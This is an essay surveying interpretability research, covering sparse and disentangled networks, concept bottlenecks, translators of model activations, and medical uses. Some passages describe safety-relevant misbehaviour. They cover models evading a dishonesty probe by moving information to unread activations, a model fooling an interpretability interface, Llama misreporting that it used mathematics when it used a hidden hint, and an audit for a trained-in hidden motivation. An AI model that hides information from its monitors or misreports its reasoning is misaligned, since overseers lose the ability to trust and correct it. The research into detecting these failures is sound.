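Guide Labs had to settle on 33,732 concepts before it could train Steerling. Other researchers only try to make a network's parts few, separate and simple, and leave people to work out afterwards what each part means. This allows for features that nobody has a word for, in a form people can examine. But there are many ways to divide a network into simple parts, and the one that results from training may not be the one people would choose.

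### Separate variables, but which ones?

One version of this idea is disentanglement, the separation of independent factors of the data into separate variables. For pictures of squares that differ only in size and brightness, a disentangled representation has one variable that changes only with size and another that changes only with brightness. Researchers hoped that networks could learn such variables from unlabelled pictures. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that this is impossible in general.

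Two normal variables are enough to show why. Let size $z_1$ and brightness $z_2$ be independent, each with a standard normal distribution. Their joint density is

$$p(z_1, z_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-(z_1^2 + z_2^2)/2}$$

This depends only on the distance from the origin, so the cloud of data points is round and looks the same after any rotation. A turn of 45 degrees, like the one that mixed dogs and cars in the example of Bau and colleagues' experiment, gives

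$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The new variables are also independent and standard normal. A program could sample $u_1$ and $u_2$, compute the size as $(u_1 - u_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and the brightness as $(u_1 + u_2)/\sqrt{2}$, and produce the same pictures equally often. But raising $u_1$ by 1 makes the square larger and brighter, by about 0.7 each. A method that has only the pictures cannot determine which pair of variables is the human one.

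The theorem covers any set of two or more independent variables $z$ with a density. For any such set, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, but each component of $f(z)$ depends on every component of $z$ almost everywhere. To construct such a function, one can stretch each variable until it is normally distributed, rotate, and then undo the stretching. Rotation alone doesn't work for every distribution. For example, two uniform variables fill a square, and tilting the square changes their distribution.

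The theorem doesn't rule out success on real data, which may have structure that favours some variables over others. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) concludes that a method needs explicit supervision, implicit supervision or built-in assumptions:

- **Labels.** If people label the pictures with size and brightness, the labels pick out those variables directly.
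- **Known relations between examples.** If two video frames differ only in brightness, then $z_2$ changes and $z_1$ doesn't, whereas $u_1$ and $u_2$ both change.
- **Assumptions about the data.** Independent component analysis can recover independent factors that combine linearly, provided they aren't normally distributed. Two uniform factors, for instance, fill a parallelogram whose edges reveal the original axes. There is generally no such guarantee if the factors can combine in any nonlinear way.

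Sparse autoencoders assume that features are sparse, meaning that each is usually zero. If this is true, many data points lie on or near the axes, and rotating the axes would break that pattern. The assumption therefore selects the variables that make the data sparse, which are human concepts only if those concepts are sparse too.

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets with known factors. The random starting point and the training settings seemed to matter more than the method, and the researchers couldn't pick out the well-disentangled models without labels. They also didn't find that disentanglement reduced the number of examples needed to learn later tasks.

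### Favouring single neurons

Language model designers can give features a reason to line up with individual neurons. Anthropic's Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, did this by changing the function that computes a neuron's activation. In their version, called SoLU, each neuron's value depends on the others in its layer:

$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

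A feature that uses one neuron out of four, with values (4, 0, 0, 0), becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). A feature of the same strength spread across all four, (2, 2, 2, 2), becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The spread-out feature's length falls from 4 to 1, so features that use a single neuron keep far more of their strength.

SoLU on its own made a model perform like one 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the loss by adding layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size. They then compared SoLU models with ordinary ones at five sizes. Evaluators spent a minute or two on each neuron, without knowing which model it came from, and called it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to 60%. At 64 layers, or about 50 billion parameters,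 it raised the share only from 33% to 42%.

The repair also undid part of the constraint, because normalisation scales weak patterns back up, so a feature that SoLU had shrunk could still affect later layers. One neuron seemed to represent "left" and "right", but many of its weaker activations after normalisation had nothing to do with either word. Elhage and colleagues suspected that SoLU made some features easier to read and hid others. They later warned that their test covered only strong activations and was a poor guide to whether a neuron has a single meaning. Cammarata's retrained image classifier suggests that ordinary architectural changes may also produce readable neurons, although he too relied largely on his own judgement.

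Elhage and colleagues considered the possibility that some unreadable neurons represent real features that are hard for people to understand. SoLU could make such an alien feature easier to find by giving it its own neuron, but it could not make the feature easier to understand.

### Removing most of the connections

Even a neuron with a clear meaning is hard to follow if it has thousands of connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI therefore trained small language models on Python code with nearly all the weights at zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After every training step, they kept the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They still calculated an update for every weight, so a weight at zero could become nonzero again if its update was large enough. They kept all the weights at first and gradually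 fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

To measure the effect, the team wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it while everything outside the circuit was held at its average activation. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on its task.

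One circuit closes a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It uses an attention head, a component that copies information from earlier tokens. Each earlier token has a key, which helps to determine how much weight the head gives it, and a value, which is what the head copies:

1. In the first layer, one neuron is positive for both kinds of opening mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
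2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first of these neurons as the key, so it gives most weight to the opening mark.
3. The head uses the other neuron as the value, so it copies a positive number if the mark was double and a negative number if it was single.
4. The copied number raises the score of the matching closing mark.

The circuit has nine connections and 12 nodes, each of which is a neuron or another single number in the computation. Its main components have only 41 connections in the entire model, so the team is optimistic that someone could trace the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

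Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, rather than counting the brackets as a programmer would. One open bracket in ten tokens gives an average of 0.1, and two give 0.2. But two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, which is lower than the average for the short list with one bracket. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail to close long nested lists properly, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Correctly predicting an error is better evidence of understanding than finding a plausible label.

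### What weight sparsity costs

Making a model of fixed size sparser reduces its capability. Making it larger without adding nonzero weights improves both capability and interpretability, but weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power to train and run than ordinary models of similar capability. The team also couldn't keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a limit that *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, still describes as a challenge.

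Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to build a leading model this way. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a member of the team calls the need to train a special model "a downside of our approach", but considers it worth accepting because the circuits are so clean. The team would rather use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. In a preliminary test, they trained a sparse model together with a translation between its activations and those of an ordinary model. When they changed the quotation type in the sparse model from double to single and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark.

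The small circuits may also be less faithful than they look. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) mostly reproduced the reduction in circuit size using simple stories, then tested a nonsense task where sentences about a boy had to continue with "is" and sentences about a girl with "when". The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got more than 95% right, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she". Since the search can find a circuit even for a nonsense task, it may assemble circuits that the model never uses.

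Another of Drori's tests used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The two names always had opposite genders in the examples used to search for circuits, so a circuit could choose the pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second's. The original model also got 81% of same-gender sentences right, so it must usually have matched the first name. Many of the extracted circuits instead used the opposite of the second name's gender. Drori attributes this to the search rather than to sparse training, and acknowledges that holding removed nodes at zero instead of at their average may have made the circuits less faithful.

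Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided choosing tasks by examining one weight at a time. They set the weight to zero, collected the places where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing them. One weight, for example, mattered at the Python words "import" and "from". They then tested the rule on new text by restoring the weight only where the rule applied. If $L_0$ is the model's normal loss, $L_{\varnothing}$ its loss without the weight and $L_f$ its loss with the weight restored under rule $f$, then

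$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_{\varnothing} - L_0}$$

A rule counted as good if restoring the weight where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the effect, and restoring it everywhere else recovered no more than 25%. Over repeated tests, about 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models had rules that met both thresholds, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models.

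This result doesn't rely on the circuit search, and it supports the claim that sparse training makes models easier to read. Most weights still failed, but that doesn't mean they are alien. Many had too little effect to measure reliably, and the rules could describe only nearby tokens, not meanings such as "this phrase refers to a person". Even a rule that passes explains only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

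### Letting only a few neurons be active

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited the number of active neurons instead of the number of connections. Their five-layer model, trained on children's stories, has 8,192 neurons per layer, but for each token it keeps only the eight highest activations and sets the others to zero. Unlike SoLU, this leaves no weak activations that could carry hidden features.

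A language model described 100 of the neurons based on their strongest activations, then used each description to distinguish text that activated the neuron from text that didn't. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons from an ordinary model that predicted text equally well and 50% for guessing. In 14 of 15 further examples, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to reproduce at least 95% of the probability that the model being studied gave its prediction, and the median was 12. The researchers found these circuits by setting the other neurons to zero, so Drori's objection may apply to them too.

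The ordinary model needed only 1,024 neurons per layer to predict text as well, an eighth as many. From 35 models of different widths, Korznikov and colleagues estimated the loss as

$$L = 1.696\, M^{-0.038} K^{-0.015}$$

where $M$ sets the width and $K$ is the number of neurons that can be active. Cutting $K$ from 64 to 8 raises the loss, but making the layers about 2.3 times wider makes up for it. That is a much gentler trade than 100 to 1,000 times the computing power, though the formula comes from very small models and very simple text.

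The model is also useful for testing interpretability tools, because its designers know exactly which neurons produced each output. They trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer's outputs and compared its features with the directions the neurons actually add. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the closest features averaged only 0.47. A method that also used the layer's inputs averaged 0.71. Researchers who had only the autoencoder's features could easily mistake oddities produced by the tool for properties of the network.

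The three constraints make different things easier:

| Constraint | What becomes easier | Main cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
| SoLU | Naming a neuron from its strong activations | Other features can hide in weak activations |
| Few nonzero weights | Tracing how parts produce an answer | 100 to 1,000 times more computing power |
| Few active neurons | Describing each neuron and listing the active ones | Wider layers, with many connections left to trace |

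None of them requires a neuron, or the method a network uses, to be familiar.

### Adding numbers by turning a circle

The clearest example of a simple but unexpected method comes from a network that learned to add. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 112, as hours do on a clock, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network first memorised the 30% of possible sums in its training data, and it got nearly all the others right only after about 10,000 passes through that data.

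People usually add and then subtract 113 if the total is too large. The network instead turns each number into an angle and adds the angles:

1. It represents each input $a$ by $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. This places the number on a circle, and $k$ sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round it.
2. It combines the angles of the two inputs, $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$, using identities from school trigonometry, such as

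$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha \cos\beta - \sin\alpha \sin\beta$$

3. It gives every possible answer $c$ a score based on $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is correct.
4. It adds the scores for five values of $k$, namely 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

A single value of $k$ would barely separate some wrong answers from the correct one. With $k = 14$, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. If all five values count equally, the correct answer scores 5 in total and that wrong answer scores only 1.4.

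Nanda and colleagues discovered the method after noticing "surprising periodicity" in the activations, which rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers changed. When they removed the five frequencies, the network did no better than guessing. Removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

A word list would not have helped identify these neurons. One neuron's activation follows a wave with $k = 42$, which repeats about every 2.7 numbers, and the numbers that activate it have nothing obvious in common. Yet sines, cosines and rotation are all human concepts, and anyone who knows them can follow the method. Only their use in adding whole numbers was unfamiliar. A neuron is therefore not necessarily alien because its strongest examples make no sense, but understanding these neurons took a full analysis of a tiny network whose task the researchers already knew.

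A preference for simplicity helped to produce this unfamiliar method. The researchers used weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights during training and which removed the memorised answers once the trigonometric method was in place. Without weight decay or a similar pressure towards simplicity, the network didn't learn to generalise. Yet the task and the preference for simplicity don't determine which method a network learns. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes later work in which changing the training settings led networks to do the same sums by qualitatively different mechanisms.

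## Whether networks should be made to use human concepts

Nanda and colleagues' network learned on its own to add by rotating angles, and it gets the right answers. Whether it should have been made to add the way humans do depends on what people want from it. People who call for networks with human-aligned concepts want at least three different things, and an argument for one may not support the others.

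### Three demands under one name

Koh and colleagues' classifier and Steerling meet a demand for predictions that pass through named concepts. AligNet meets a demand for human similarity judgments. Weight-sparse models meet a demand for simple parts, which researchers can study whether or not the parts are familiar. Common reasons for wanting human-aligned concepts support different demands:

| Reason | Named concepts | Human similarity judgments | Simple parts |
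|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor should be able to check and correct a diagnosis | Yes | No | Only if the doctor can interpret them |
| A classifier should cope with unusual photographs | No | Yes, on AligNet's results | No |
| Scientists should be able to learn what a network has found | No, and a fixed list may prevent it | No | Yes |

A network can judge similarity exactly as people do without having any neurons that people can name, because rotating a layer leaves every similarity unchanged. AligNet's gains on difficult photographs are therefore no reason to add a concept bottleneck. Making a network's parts simpler doesn't guarantee that people can name them either. The essay *A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability* points out that a layer can have few active neurons that each respond to many unrelated things, and that perfectly separated factors may mean nothing to people. Steerling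 does have named concepts, but they come after 32 layers that nobody has simplified.

### Checking a decision and correcting it

The best-known case for models that people can read comes from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that courts and hospitals should use readable models instead of opaque ones with explanations attached. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs. If people enter each one wrongly 1% of the time, the chance of at least one error in 130 is

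$$1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 0.73$$

A short list of rules made about as many errors of each kind as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Because the list needs only three inputs, the chance of a data-entry error falls to about 3%. A judge can also see what the rules leave out, whereas Rudin suspects that many judges don't know COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is.

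A program called CORELS found the rules by minimising

$$\text{share of cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, the program adds a rule only if the rule reduces error by at least one percentage point. Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from finding and fixing faults in the data, which readable models made easier.

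This evidence holds for tables of facts such as age and prior offences, which are already human concepts. A photograph consists of pixels, so a network has to detect the concepts first. Rudin expects that designers can build some kinds of readability into image models without losing accuracy, but the best bottleneck classifiers for birds and skin lesions still lose a few percentage points.

Rudin's policy proposal allows for such cases, since it would forbid an opaque model in certain high-stakes uses only where a readable one performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate readable ones are. Rudin also holds that what counts as interpretable depends on the field, and that a model can qualify by obeying a known physical law or having few terms. Her argument therefore calls for a model its users can check, which need not be a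 network built from named concepts.

### Explanations made after training

Rudin also argues that explanations of an opaque model are unreliable. If the explanation is a simpler model that agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong about the original in the other 10% of cases, and the user doesn't know which. Even if the two models always agreed, they might work differently. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so COMPAS could produce the same pattern without using race directly.

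Madsen and colleagues trace the problem to training, which optimizes an ordinary network only for its predictions. A probe can find a concept that the network never uses, and sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points find different features. Two equally accurate networks can also give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. With a fixed concept library, retraining changes the network's weights but not the vocabulary of its explanations.

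They ask a faithful explanation to predict what happens when someone intervenes. If it implies that removing a concept will change a word's score by $\hat{\Delta}$, and the real change is $\Delta$, then

$$|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}| \le \xi$$

for some small tolerance $\xi$. The intervention must also leave the network in a kind of state that it met in training, since its response to anything else may be meaningless.

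This is a sensible standard. Building concepts into a network makes it easier to meet, but explanations made after training can sometimes meet it too, as when Nanda and colleagues predicted which frequencies the adding network needed. In one of Rudin's own examples, a network for reading chest X-rays had learned to use the word "portable", which appears on images from one type of machine. Rudin accepts that an explanation made after training would also have revealed this problem.

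### Four objections

A network restricted to named concepts can't use knowledge that nobody has named. Rudin answers that if a pattern is important enough to improve an opaque model's predictions, a readable model might find it too. This argument works when people can express the pattern in quantities they already measure, but it is less convincing for AlphaZero's plans, which even the researchers who found them struggled to name.

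Human categories can also be wrong, or work better for some people than for others. Doctors developed the standard scale for knee arthritis decades ago in white British populations. In one large US collection of X-rays, Black patients reported considerably more knee pain than other patients, and the standard grade accounted for only 9% of the difference. When researchers trained a network to predict patients' reported pain from the images, its predictions accounted for 43%. The grade and the other signs that radiologists usually record explained only 73% of the variation in those predictions, so the network was probably also using something in the knee that nobody has identified, which a bottleneck made from the usual signs would have excluded.

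Defenders of named concepts can reply that people can debate and revise a written list, whereas an opaque network's assumptions are hidden. That is true, but in this case it took an unrestricted network to show that the list was incomplete.

A familiar label can also give false assurance. Madsen and colleagues imagine a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender. The model's explanation correctly states how much the score will fall if someone turns "sports" down, so it passes a numerical check, but the reader doesn't learn that gender affected the answer. A feature named only by a number would at least prompt someone to investigate. They respond by making the accuracy of the name a separate requirement, which is right in principle but harder to test than the accuracy of the numbers.

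The remaining objection is to rewarding readability during training. Any readability score measures something that usually goes along with being understandable, such as having few active neurons. Training makes whatever changes raise the score most easily, and these may alter how the computation looks without making it easier to understand. *A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability* gives the example of a neuron that responds to exactly one arbitrary token. It would score well on a test for having a single meaning, but a person would learn almost nothing from it.

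Olah and his co-authors saw this danger when they proposed giving a network feedback on how it reaches a decision. They warned, in a passage quoted in Hubinger's post on Olah's views, that optimising a model to look right in their interface "may lead to the model fooling us".

Suppose a probe measures dishonesty from the first of two activations, and training penalises a high reading. Training can remove the penalty by making the network more honest or by moving the same information to the second activation, which the probe doesn't read. The second change can happen without the network intending to deceive.

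### Choosing what a network learns from each example

Goodfire, the company where Cammarata works, wants to influence a network's concepts without prescribing them. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) proposes looking at what each training example would teach and keeping only the wanted part. It rejects "hard-wiring specific preconceptions into the model".

The essay's example is a text in which someone does simple arithmetic while talking like a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic and also starts to talk like a pirate all the time. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire scores each feature $i$ that a sparse autoencoder finds:

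$$s_i = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_{i,t}\,(d_i \cdot g_t)$$

$T$ is the number of tokens, $f_{i,t}$ is the feature's strength at token $t$, $d_i$ is its direction, and $g_t$ is the gradient, which describes how changing the activations at that token would change the error. The example would affect features with large scores most. Someone who reads those features' labels can then choose to keep the arithmetic and reject the pirate talk.

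Deleting the pirate direction from the update doesn't work, because the model finds another way to represent the style. Goodfire therefore looks for methods that don't oppose what the model learns from the data. In its work on reducing invented facts, it ran a probe on a frozen copy of the model and used the probe's readings as rewards. Because the copy doesn't change, the model being trained can't avoid detection by moving information between its own activations. Goodfire reports that the method kept working over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect invented facts in the trained model. The model might still fool the probe by learning to write falsehoods that the frozen copy fails to recognise.

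Goodfire also suggests using some interpretability tools for training and keeping others for testing, but it acknowledges that tools built on the same assumptions may share blind spots. So far its techniques shape only fairly simple behaviours.

Unlike a bottleneck, this approach lets a network keep a useful feature that has no name. But people still use labels to choose between lessons, so a mislabelled feature could lead them to keep the wrong lesson.

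### Training a translator instead

Other researchers would leave the network unchanged and train a second model to describe it. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues for giving the second model a task it can do well only by learning how the network works, such as predicting the network's behaviour from its activations. The second model must also present what it has learned in a form people can use. On this view, sparse features are valuable because people can inspect them, whether or not they are the network's true units.

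Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, built such an assistant for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the research group Transluce:

1. An encoder reads the model's activations and keeps the 16 strongest of 32,768 learned concepts for each token.
2. A decoder, which is a lightly modified copy of the model, sees only those concepts and learns to predict the text that comes next.
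3. The researchers freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about the model.

The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't select concepts to suit a particular answer. The design uses the bottleneck from Koh and colleagues, but it restricts the assistant rather than the original model, whose performance doesn't change.

The assistant was most useful where the model's own account was poor. When the prompt included a secret hint giving the answer to a prime number problem, Llama used the hint but, when asked, usually claimed to have used clever mathematics. The assistant's decoder revealed the hint more often than Llama did, although it did best with the bottleneck removed. For one type of prompt that tricks the model into giving dangerous instructions, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the decoder's success, so the 16 concepts left out a lot of useful information.

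People can also look up which concepts an answer came from. When Llama refused harmful requests, its refusals usually mentioned the user's safety, but the decoder's output mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the strongest concepts had a description that included legal contexts. That description also included full stops and references to future events, so the match is weak evidence unless the concept is much less active on harmless requests.

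An activation oracle is a translator that answers questions about a network's activations without first converting them into a list of concepts. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes training oracles for four models, on about a million examples each, and applying them to retrained versions of those models without training the oracles further. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check.

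A translator's fluent answer may also come from its own knowledge rather than from the model it is meant to interpret. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) gave translators the kind of questions used in earlier tests, such as which currency a country uses. A trained translator for Llama answered 64% correctly from the activations. Llama also answered 64% correctly when given only the original text and the question, so the test didn't require access to the network's internals. When the researchers made sure the translator knew facts that the target model didn't, it often answered from its own knowledge.

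### When a translator's text only looks like an explanation

Natural language autoencoders have a built-in check. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a model to turn an activation into text and another to rebuild the activation from that text alone. If $h$ is the original activation, $\hat{h}$ the rebuilt one and $\bar{h}$ the average, the quality of the round trip is

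$$1 - \frac{\sum \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

A score of 1 means a perfect copy, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

The method has found things that other tools missed. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a contest in which an auditor had to find the hidden motivation that researchers had trained into a model. The auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time with the translations and less than 3% of the time without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. Anthropic warns that the translations sometimes include details that aren't in the text the model was reading.

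The round trip rewards any text from which the second copy can rebuild the activation, even if the text is false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Translators normally start by imitating another model's guesses about what the activations represent. When the researchers started one on deliberately false guesses instead, it scored 0.68 after training, compared with 0.70 for a normal one, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. As training improved the normal translator's round trips, the share of its claims that were plausible also fell, from 21% to 7.6%. One likely reason the false descriptions scored so well is that they still quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word contributes most to rebuilding the activation.

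Anthropic's translator for a much larger model did better, but while 64% of its claims about general themes were plausible, only 24% of those about details were. Leaving the original network unchanged avoids rewarding it for looking readable, but the translator is then rewarded for the same thing. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposes rewarding predictions that researchers can check against the network's behaviour, which makes it harder for the translator to score well with empty text.

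### A classifier with agreed clinical signs

The case for named concepts is as strong for knee X-rays as anywhere. Radiologists agree on signs such as bone spurs and can see them on the image, and a mistake affects a particular patient. Koh and colleagues' bottleneck model graded arthritis as accurately as an ordinary network, so a hospital that wants only the standard grade has little reason to accept an opaque model. A translator would add a second model that might be wrong, and a doctor couldn't tell from human-like similarity judgments which sign to correct.

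The answer changes if the hospital wants to predict pain or decide who might benefit from surgery. The agreed signs are incomplete for these purposes, and they miss more in some groups of patients than in others. An unrestricted network could run alongside the readable one, and a large disagreement between them would be a reason to re-examine the patient. Rudin accepts opaque models in a similar role, as a baseline during development. But the unrestricted network shouldn't make the decision alone, because it explained only 16% of the variation in reported pain, against 10% for the standard grade, and its developers couldn't say which features of the knee it used.

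What matters most here is whether the named signs contain nearly everything relevant to the outcome, and whether the person responsible can check them.

### A model used to find new biology

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026) describes a case in which a list of concepts written in advance would have been a handicap. Pleiades, a model from the company Prima Mente, learned from human DNA and the chemical marks on it. A classifier built on Pleiades could detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood. Earlier research had linked the disease to changes in the chemical marks, so the list would probably have consisted mainly of such changes.

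Goodfire used a sparse autoencoder to find the nine features that contributed most to the classifier's performance. All nine were strongly correlated with the length of the DNA fragments, which the researchers hadn't expected. They built a simple model from 11 measurements of fragment length and tested it on 25 people from a separate study. Its AUC was 0.78. A model that used only the chemical marks had an AUC of 0.55, close to random guessing. With so few people, the uncertainty ranges overlap (0.56 to 0.95 and 0.29 to 0.79), so the difference could be due to chance.

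This resembles what Olah calls microscope AI in Hubinger's post, where people train a model to predict, study what it has learned, and act on that knowledge themselves. Simple parts helped here, and named concepts were useful only after the discovery. The case also supports Rudin's reply about hidden patterns, because a readable model could use the pattern once someone had pointed it out. But, as in Boge's examples from physics, the researchers could recognise fragment length because it was already a familiar quantity. A translator trained on ordinary text would not have had a word for an unfamiliar quantity either.

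No patient's treatment depends on the model yet, so experiments matter more here than familiar names. Goodfire cautions that fragment length could reflect sample collection methods rather than the disease. If the signal holds up in tests on larger groups and doctors start to use it, they will need to check individual results, and the 11-measurement model would suit that task better than Pleiades.
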